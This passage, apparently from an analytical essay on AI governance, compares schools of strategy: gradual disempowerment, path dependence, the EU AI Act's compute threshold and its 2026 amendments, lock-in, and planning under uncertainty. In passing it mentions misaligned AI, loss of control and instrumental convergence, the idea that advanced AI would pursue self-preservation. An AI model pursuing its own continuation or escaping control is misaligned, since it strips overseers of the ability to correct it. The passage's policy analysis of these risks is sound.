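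Dafoe supports his view with large historical patterns. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war economic growth paths within a decade of the Second World War, and the transistor density of chips rose at a steady rate for many years. These patterns suggest that individual choices often cancel out, but they don't show that any particular use of AI is inevitable.

Social constructivists instead study the decisions behind a technology. Early designers of the bicycle, for example, had competing ideas of what it should be, and today's design was not certain to win. Some critics of AI companies similarly argue that talk of AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine a different kind of AI and gives developers an excuse. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need a realistic idea of what is possible, so that they can work where their efforts will last. He also thinks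 the constructivists' detailed histories explain particular decisions well but large trends poorly.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. He says that in their account, feedback only makes the danger worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that people also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

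Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, but they say much more about the incentives to give in than about unions, parties or protest movements. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed. Duvenaud's account includes plenty of conflict and ends with governments restricting freedom.

### Influence that many people never had

Critics who start from political economy, the study of how wealth and power shape each other, think much of this has already happened. Jedlička observes that about seven technology giants and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI. They said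 its focus on hypothetical dangers distracted from the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power. They also said the AI race resulted from decisions made for profit and was not inevitable.

Others focus on poorer countries. *Decolonial AI*, a 2020 paper by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, describes how companies test systems on people in poorer countries and use low-paid workers there to label data, while richer countries dominate rule-making. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of them.

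These critics agree with the structural school that AI can concentrate power and that companies should not write their own rules. Kulveit and colleagues cite work arguing that corporations can already be legally obliged to harm people where regulation is weak. The critics reject the idea that humanity is a single group that has power now and may lose it to machines. They would also say that competition results from laws on ownership, labour and monopoly, which governments can change today.

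Writers who focus on the long term can reply that the bargaining power poor people have comes largely from others needing their work. Workers who label data can stop a project by striking, but only until AI can label the data itself. On this view, today's inequality could become much harder to reverse.

The critics point out that the scenario of a state living on AI revenue leaves out the many states that would have none. If an American company's AI replaced a poorer country's call centres, that country would lose the wages and the taxes on them, and could not easily tax the company's profits. A basic income paid for by the United States would not help the poorer country's people unless governments agreed to share revenue across borders.

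### Would loyal AI protect people?

One objection is that the mechanism is vague. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways to lose influence, but don't establish how likely the process is, how fast it would happen, or when it would become irreversible. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep some small income forever. If the economy grew a thousandfold, even 0.1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. He answers that this income would depend on others respecting the property of people who contributed nothing to an economy they no longer understood.

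Another objection is that AI which faithfully served people would help them defend their interests. It could invest their savings, expose manipulation and warn politicians that they were losing control. Leaders with such advice would be unlikely to give up power by accident. Gradual disempowerment would then happen only if the AI was misaligned or if a few people took control, and each of those dangers has its own remedies.

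Defenders of the argument reply that an honest AI adviser does not remove competition, since it might correctly tell a director that keeping people in charge would bankrupt the company. The most capable AI may also serve companies and ministries, whose interests differ from those of ordinary people. And someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but would have nothing to fall back on if their labour were worthless.

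These replies show that most people could lose influence even if AI was loyal to its owners. But the owners themselves would have both the means and the motive to keep control, so the structural argument is more persuasive about power concentrating in a few hands than about everyone losing it to machines. Duvenaud thinks misaligned AI or a faster takeover will most likely interrupt gradual disempowerment partway through, and he does not treat it as a replacement for the usual fears about AI.

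### What to measure, and how to keep people necessary

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. Telling whether AI is helping people or displacing them is harder. A minister who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations may have an excellent adviser or may have stopped thinking about them. Researchers could put deliberately bad recommendations into training exercises and record how many of them officials reject each year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even for armed forces alone, and suggests long-term studies to detect it early.

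*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index of one person's disempowerment. The index is what the person could originally have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve with an AI's advice, both judged by their original goals. Someone who could reach 60 alone but reaches only 50 with advice has lost 10. A weakness of the index is that it misses the dependence on the adviser that develops as skills fade with disuse. If the person reaches 80 with advice but could now reach only 40 without it, the index still compares 80 with the original 60 and records a gain.

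It is also unclear which institutions would keep people necessary. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces profits, the harder companies will try to evade it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

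A law that requires a human signature keeps a person involved, but that person may sign everything. People would have more influence if their refusal had consequences. For example, a government might need an elected parliament's consent each year to spend its AI revenue, and human officers' consent to use force against citizens. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing oil-rich countries that adopted such controls before the oil money arrived with those that tried to add them afterwards. If the early controls lasted much longer, governments would have good reason to act while they still depend on their citizens' taxes.

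## How far will today's rules and institutions bind later ones?

Controls that a country adopts before AI makes it rich will protect people afterwards only if those controls remain in force. The institution-building school depends on early rules lasting, since it wants to govern later systems by building on today's laws and agencies. But those rules also have to change as AI does, because a rule that suits the chatbots of the 2020s may be useless or harmful for the systems that replace them.

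### Why early choices persist

One cause of path dependence is sunk cost, or money already spent that can't be recovered. A company that has paid to comply with a rule can keep following it cheaply. If a better rule would save the company €200,000 a year but cost €3 million to adopt, the change would take 15 years to pay for itself, so the company will probably defend the old rule.

Rules also create organised groups with an interest in keeping them. Auditors sell the checks that a law requires, and officials build careers on enforcing it. They would lose a lot from repeal, whereas the many people who would each gain a little seldom organise. Rules also persist because judges follow earlier decisions and legislators copy definitions from existing laws.

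Treaties can be harder still to change. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds only the countries that accept it, so any country can keep the old text. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the last significant agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged. Small choices of wording can last just as long. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies contain vastly more resources than the Moon. It is still unclear which private uses of those resources the treaty forbids.

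In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can steer a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He advised people to prefer decisions they can correct cheaply.

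### Three kinds of early rule

Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* includes three approaches to regulation, which are the branches of the institution-building school:

- Anticipatory rules expressly address future transformative AI. For example, a law could require a licence before any company lets AI systems design their successors without human help.
- Path-setting rules govern today's AI in ways that set good precedents. If developers must report serious accidents with chatbots, regulators will already have trained staff and working procedures when accidents become more dangerous.
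- Adaptation-enabling rules keep institutions easy to change, for example by letting an agency update a technical definition without new legislation.

The branches can conflict. A precedent is valuable because later governments find it hard to abandon, but flexibility makes abandoning it easier, since an agency that can tighten a definition on its own can also loosen it under new leadership. A path-setting rule may also set the wrong precedent. Requiring safety tests before release implies that release is the dangerous moment, yet the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. A rule written for future systems might have covered testing and internal use, but it could have been wrong in some other way, as the royal commission was about dust.

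Maas leans towards flexible institutions because they preserve options. He is warier of the anticipatory branch, which may lead people to recommend far-reaching, hard-to-reverse steps while they still know little. He also considers the adaptation-enabling branch relatively underexplored.

A conditional rule can avoid part of the conflict, because companies have less reason to fight a rule that does not yet affect them. Forethought suggests that limits on the use of space could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. For AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. But somebody will have to judge whether the condition has been met, and by then the companies will have much more at stake.

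### The AI Act's threshold

The European Union's AI Act contains all three kinds of rule. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 as a law about the uses of AI, with stricter duties for riskier ones. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), national governments and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, during negotiations.

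That chapter sets a training compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A draft reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a* contained this figure and the Commission's power to change it, and the final law kept both. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, test for weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

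Because the threshold can misclassify models, the Act allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no such risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

The Commission must also amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which could mean raising it or lowering it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, a threshold that kept pace with the largest models would rise from 10<sup>25</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two and a half years. But a threshold that kept covering the same abilities would have to fall, because as training becomes more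 efficient, models need less compute to reach them. The Commission therefore has to decide whether the law should cover the leading models or all models above a fixed level of danger.

In February, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The amended text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

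### What Europe changed instead

Legislators changed other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisory bodies.

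| Part of the Act | Original rule | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Unchanged by the amendments |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | From August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | From August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that their staff have it | Companies must take measures to support it |
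| Banned practices | Included social scoring and manipulation | Also include making intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | From August 2026 | In force as planned |

The Commission could have changed the threshold without new legislation but did not, while legislators rewrote parts of the law that were harder to change in about eight months. The legal power to change a rule seems to matter less than whether influential people want it changed. Companies facing the high-risk duties had an imminent deadline and a clear reason to lobby. Nobody had as strong a reason to demand a new threshold by a particular date.

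The evidence is mixed on whether sunk costs protect rules. If they did so reliably, duties that companies already followed would have been safer than duties that had not begun. The duties that had applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025 survived, but legislators weakened the literacy rule even though it had applied since February 2025.

A delay can also have permanent effects. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The 16-month delay therefore lets companies introduce more systems that may never have to meet the requirements, although stricter rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.

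Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are largely cosmetic and only give the EU more time. If she is right, the Act is a good example of path dependence, since lawmakers kept its basic structure even though they admitted it was too burdensome. Someone who wanted the original deadlines could see the same events as evidence of erosion. The new deadlines are fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are ready, but the old deadlines were also fixed, and lawmakers postponed them.

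It is too early to say how strictly the Commission will use its new powers. In late August 2026 it asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), it was reviewing their replies in October and had not established any violations. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

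Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier-AI laws. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York revised its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law more closely. Path-setting is supposed to work through this kind of copying, though copying can also spread a mistake from one state to another. Congress could override all three laws with a federal one.

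### Could AI make lock-in permanent?

People can eventually change all of these laws. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could make some arrangements last as long as civilisation does. Rulers have always died, and they could not fully control what their successors believed. New technologies, rebellions and foreign enemies have also overthrown many regimes. AGI could remove most of these causes of change.

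MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It makes all military and police AI obey the constitution and consult this AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check that the working versions have not drifted from their goals.

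Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it.

MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say it happens when the range of possible long-run outcomes becomes much narrower. Although the term usually suggests that nobody can change an arrangement, this definition also covers cases where rulers could change their minds but almost certainly won't.

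A government could gain permanent control in stages, by securing its power for 10 years, using that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of failure changes from stage to stage. If the government had a 10% chance of failing at every stage, it would have only a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which together would last more than 10,000 years. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

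The argument assumes that no rival can interfere and that developers can align an AGI so well that it keeps its goals indefinitely, which nobody can do today. MacAskill thinks such long-lasting effects are reasonably likely to begin within our lifetimes, but this is his own judgement, with no comparable historical case to test it against. If he is right, today's laws may matter mostly through their influence on who holds power when such AI arrives, and their exact wording could disappear long before then.

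### Which decisions can wait?

One response is to leave these problems to superintelligent advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases, such as drug discovery, where there is little reason to search by hand if AI will soon do it far better. They also expect nanotechnology and tools for shaping people's preferences to arrive late enough that most preparation can wait, although they think a few people should become experts now.

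Other problems would arise before the advisers existed. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power, and any later superintelligence would then work for that group. Negotiating a treaty or replacing a country's leaders can take years, and better advice would not necessarily speed this up. Governments are setting precedents on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027.

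Another opportunity exists only while nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise now to share power and respect the other's sovereignty if it wins. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the promise and might have little reason to keep an earlier one, so the agreement would need enforcement that still worked against a much stronger winner.

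Sometimes it is best to agree early to postpone a decision. For example, countries could agree not to send settlers or machines beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to ask better advisers how to divide the resources there. Countries would give up very little by agreeing to this while nobody is able to go. All of these arguments for acting early are weaker if AI develops slowly, because ordinary institutions would then have time to respond.

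### Rules that expire

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, so that major laws and institutions lapse after a period such as 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next. MacAskill finds temporary arrangements most compelling where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should govern an AGI project.

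His example of success is Intelsat's interim agreements. Their terms favoured the United States, but other countries joined more readily because the agreements were temporary.

Twenty years could be far too long for a rule on AI to last. If a century of technological progress took only a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, a two-year rule would span as much change as a twenty-year rule used to. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire once the world has done a set amount of computing. If the amount of computing grew 2.5-fold each year, a law set to expire after 20 times its first year's total would lapse during its fourth year. But whoever owned most of the chips could make the law expire sooner by using them more.

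Expiry dates in earlier laws and treaties have had mixed results. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the US government 16 surveillance powers with expiry dates, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. By contrast, the 1994 ban on many assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. These are only three cases, but they suggest that officials will generally work hard to keep a power they use every day, while the people whom a restriction protects may be too scattered to get it renewed.

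MacAskill proposes both expiry dates for rules and a promise to share power after superintelligence, but the two are in tension. The promise would be worthless if it expired just as one country pulled ahead. Expiry dates therefore suit rules that grant power better than rules that limit it.

### Do early rules matter?

The opposing view is that most institutions erode, so early rules matter little in the long run. MacAskill calls this the objection that effects "wash out". There are many examples. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the 1987 missile treaty collapsed after 32 years, and US officials repeatedly revised the export limit for powerful computers. People may overestimate how long institutions last because they remember the US Constitution and forget the hundreds of arrangements that disappeared.

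Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. It argues that past instability is weak evidence about the future if technology removes the causes of that instability. This is a fair reply, but it works only if AGI arrives and has roughly the effects that MacAskill expects. Without AGI, the historical record remains the best guide.

How much early rules matter also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If each rule had a 3% chance of disappearing in any year, about 74% of today's rules would remain after ten years and about 22% after fifty. Someone who expects transformative AI within a decade therefore has good reason to care about the details of current laws, while someone who expects it in 2075 should care more about which agencies and habits of cooperation those laws leave behind.

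The schools make different assumptions about how long early arrangements will last. Supporters of a national lead assume that the winner can later give up some of its power, or that it will use permanent power well. The deterrence school would keep the present balance until states can agree on something better. If a joint project succeeded, its founding shares could last indefinitely, although the American share of Intelsat fell over time. The halt school assumes that people can lift a ban later but could never undo a misaligned superintelligence.

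Members of the pacing school hope that voluntary practices, such as embedded evaluators, will become law before companies abandon them. Members of the resilience school expect society to correct its mistakes, so irreversible steps, such as releasing model weights, pose a problem for this view. Members of the structural school think the best time to set limits on rulers is while they still need their citizens.

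### Which rules last, and how should they end?

Researchers could list the AI laws, company pledges and international declarations of the past decade and record whether each is still in force, whether anyone has enforced it, and whether later rules copied its wording. They should include failures as well as successes, and compare rules that had organised supporters with similar rules that did not. The AI Act would be an especially useful case because the 2026 amendments treated its parts so differently. After ten years, researchers could compare what happened to its threshold, its duties and its bans.

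To make a rule expire safely, its designers have to decide what happens after it ends. Companies would have an incentive to block the renewal of a licensing system if nothing took its place, but they would have a reason to negotiate a replacement if an older, stricter rule returned automatically. Former legislators and company lobbyists could test both versions in an exercise, with one team trying to let a safety rule lapse and another trying to make an emergency power permanent. The designers could then change who has to vote for renewal, how much notice people get and which protections stay in force during a deadlock.

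## How should one choose without knowing which school is right?

The schools disagree partly about facts that nobody has established, such as how hard alignment is and whether inspectors could catch a determined cheat. Governments, companies and funders have to act before they know the answers. They can work out which strategy suits each possible answer, or spread their efforts across several strategies so that they don't depend on guessing correctly.

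### Two comparisons and their premises

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) examines how the best strategy depends on two unknowns: when transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align. It compares three strategies: strategic advantage, which is close to the national-lead school's plan; a global moratorium, which is a halt; and cooperative development, in which several developers work under regulation and build defensive technology before offensive technology spreads. Cooperative development draws on the pacing, resilience and institution-building schools. The table simplifies the paper's results.

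| Time until transformative AI | Today's methods can align it | Methods now in development are needed | New methods are needed, or none will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is about three years away or less | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with strong oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
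| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Some of these results follow almost directly from the premises. If nobody can align a system, it makes no difference which country builds it, so racing cannot be right. Martin and his co-authors also assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts indifferent between them, which they admit is unrealistic. Elsewhere they rank a moratorium as the hardest to bring about. They warn that a failed one could be worse than none if it mainly slowed the most careful developers. The table therefore shows which strategy would be best if it worked, but a government also has to consider how likely each one is to work.

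The table also treats the arrival date as fixed, although the strategies would change it. A race brings transformative AI closer, so a country that chose strategic advantage with ten years left might have only five.

Barnett and Scher instead rate four scenarios on their risk of four kinds of catastrophe. Their "threat of sabotage" scenario is similar to MAIM.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
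|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, based on their stated assumptions that alignment is hard, that defences will often fail against AI-enabled attacks, and that a Halt is politically and technically feasible. If alignment were easy, the national project would carry less risk of losing control. It would also matter more which country won, since they consider a Chinese victory about as bad as an American one because they think either country's superintelligence would probably be misaligned. If defences kept up with attacks, the light-touch scenario's high rating for misuse would no longer be justified.

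The low ratings for a Halt apply only to a Halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but this doesn't raise any of the four ratings. The low rating for war is especially doubtful, since MIRI's later draft treaty would let members bomb a violator's data centres as a last resort.

The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is hard and expect dangerous AI within years or decades. Martin and his co-authors also recommend a moratorium if alignment is very hard, unless AI is more than 20 years away. The main difference is that Martin's group treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question.

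### What would an answer be worth?

A simple example shows why someone might pay for research before choosing. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates of the real chances of success.

| Strategy | If conditions are good | If conditions are bad | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National lead | 0.8 (alignment is easy) | 0.2 (alignment is hard) | 0.5 |
| Agreement | 0.9 (inspectors can verify it) | 0.3 (they cannot) | 0.6 |

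A government that has to choose now should choose the agreement. If it could first find out how hard alignment is, it should switch to the national lead if alignment is easy, with a 0.8 chance of success, and stay with the agreement if alignment is hard, with a 0.6 chance. Both answers are equally likely, so doing the research first would give it a 0.7 chance of success overall, 0.1 higher than choosing the agreement now.

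Learning whether inspectors can verify an agreement would be worth exactly as much. Learning both answers would raise the chance only to 0.725, because the second answer seldom changes the decision. So a government short of time might study whichever question it can answer sooner.

This is the case for what Maas calls the exploratory perspective, which puts research first. But research is useful only if it could change the choice. In the example, a study of alignment that was right 80% of the time would raise the chance of success to 0.64. A study that was right less than two-thirds of the time would not help, because the agreement would still be the better choice even after a finding that alignment was easy.

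Research also takes time, and superintelligence might arrive before the study is finished. If the government would then fail whatever it did, even a perfectly reliable study is worth waiting for only if the chance of such an early arrival is below about 14%. For the study that is right 80% of the time, the limit is about 6%. A delay could also remove just one of the options. If the country lost its lead during the study, it would have to choose the agreement whatever the study found.

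These drawbacks are much smaller if a government can prepare while it studies, such as by building an Off Switch. The example also assumes that the two questions are unrelated, but convincing evidence that alignment is hard could make rivals more willing to sign an agreement and let inspectors in.

### Why hasn't research settled it?

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, wrote in his 2021 essay *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They disagreed about which goals were beneficial and whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

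He blamed three obstacles, which reinforced one another. Few people had both the right skills and the field's concern with the far future. Funders could have hired people without that concern, but didn't know which goals to give them. Research could have clarified the goals, but it was hard to design projects that such people could do well.

A reader replied that hardly anyone had tried the planning methods that governments use for other long-term problems, so progress might be easier than Muehlhauser thought. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of such work privately, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. This is a problem for the exploratory perspective, because research that improves one person's decision may not bring a divided group closer to agreement.

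Muehlhauser advised many people to build skills and credibility for a later "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions would be made. He guessed that crunch time, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. His advice is much less useful to someone who thinks crunch time has already begun.

Surveys give only a partial picture of how experts divide. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 specialists to describe their theory of victory and judge 53 possible goals, and 107 responded. The organisation collected the answers in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and shares the results only on request.

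Another survey, of 111 AI experts, found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from not knowing the other side's arguments. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so teaching the term to everyone else might change few minds.

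Many individual researchers are uncertain too. In the survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues used, 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. It makes sense for people this uncertain to support more than one strategy.

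### When one strategy spoils another

A portfolio works well when its parts don't interfere with each other. One group can study alignment while another builds inspection equipment, and either can succeed even if the other fails.

Export controls on chips show how one part of a plan can undermine another. Suppose the United States plans to offer China a place in a joint project and to fall back on a national lead if China refuses. The numbers are again illustrative.

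| | Without export controls | With export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China joins | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of success if it joins | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of success if it refuses | 40% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 60% | 56% |

Export controls improve the fallback but make the whole plan worse. They would be worth having only if China's chance of joining stayed above one in three. Supporters could reply that the controls might make China more likely to join, because lifting them is one of the best things the United States has to offer. The conflict also depends on who the members are, since a coalition that leaves China out, as MacAskill's would at first, has good reason to slow China's progress.

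A halt conflicts with a national lead even more directly. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up America's technological lead and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Compromise doesn't always help either. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

When strategies conflict, the order in which a government tries them matters. Martin and his co-authors think it would be fairly easy to move from cooperative development to a race or a moratorium, but hard to leave a race once it had begun. This is a good reason to try cooperation first if there is time. They also warn that chips could keep improving during a moratorium, so AI might advance very suddenly when it ended.

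### A mixed plan from 2026

The most detailed recent attempt to combine strategies is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

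Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Countries would buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, make AI research fully transparent, spread access to AI widely, and keep the arrangement reversible. Reversibility matters because the world would keep adding chips during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so the plan calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal began. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi describes this as a version of MAIM.

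Plan A therefore borrows from the pacing, deterrence and resilience schools. It has little to offer the national-lead school, because it deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up.

A commenter in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently one of the plan's authors, estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and closer to a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. If these guesses are right, preparing for the deal's collapse may be more valuable than making the plan's inspections even stricter.

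The group gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% risk of catastrophe even if it does. A reader of the announcement objected that the plan assumes politicians will come to see AI and competition with China as a single problem. The reader also thought the American government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

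In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) plans for different levels of political will. With strong international cooperation, developers might have ten years for safety work. With only the US government's support, they might have one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. If hardly anyone in the company is willing to help, a small team would have to do what it can with limited compute.

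People who prefer the first plan still have reason to work on the others. Suppose the first plan has a 10% chance of adoption and, if adopted, an 85% chance of success, while the fallback has a 50% chance of success. Raising the chance of adoption by one percentage point adds 0.35 points to the overall chance of success. Making the fallback one point more likely to succeed adds 0.9 points, because the world will probably have to use it. But one large diplomatic breakthrough could raise the overall chance more than many small improvements to the fallback.

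### What could most schools support?

Some actions are useful under several strategies. Barnett and Scher sort their research questions into four scenarios, and find that emergency plans, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and better protection of companies' secret methods would help in all of them. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied overwhelmingly supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The survey is some years old, though, and support for audits doesn't guarantee that companies will let auditors in.

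The joint statement in Asterisk is better evidence of overlap, because its authors disagree so strongly about the long term. At the two-day workshop that led to it, participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Besides audits and public expertise, they want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent safety researchers.

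The table lists actions that fit most schools' stated aims, with the objections that would probably remain.

| Action | Who would still object |
|---|---|
| Research on alignment and on controlling AI that may be misaligned | Critics who want more attention to present harms, and people in the halt school who expect the results to come too late |
| Outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Companies that fear losing trade secrets, and opponents of regulation |
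| More technical experts in government | People who expect the industry to gain too much influence over them |
| Better protection of models against theft | The deterrence school, if it also kept rival states from watching or disabling a project |
| Prototypes of verification equipment | Supporters of a national lead who fear pressure to sign a treaty, and people worried about surveillance |
| Faster software updates and screening of DNA orders | Few people, though the halt school thinks such defences are not enough |

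Export controls are harder to classify. Kokotajlo's list of useful steps includes "enforcing or repealing" them. Either could be better than weak enforcement, which can anger China while pushing chips into smuggling networks, where inspectors would later struggle to find them.

The agreement in Asterisk may also be short-lived. In November 2025 all its authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so they could support the same preparations without deciding what to do about AGI itself. By July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. People who expect it that soon may want limits on development itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor would be much less likely to support. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, already reject such limits. Semafor reports that they criticised Plan A for assuming that superintelligence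 would destroy humanity.
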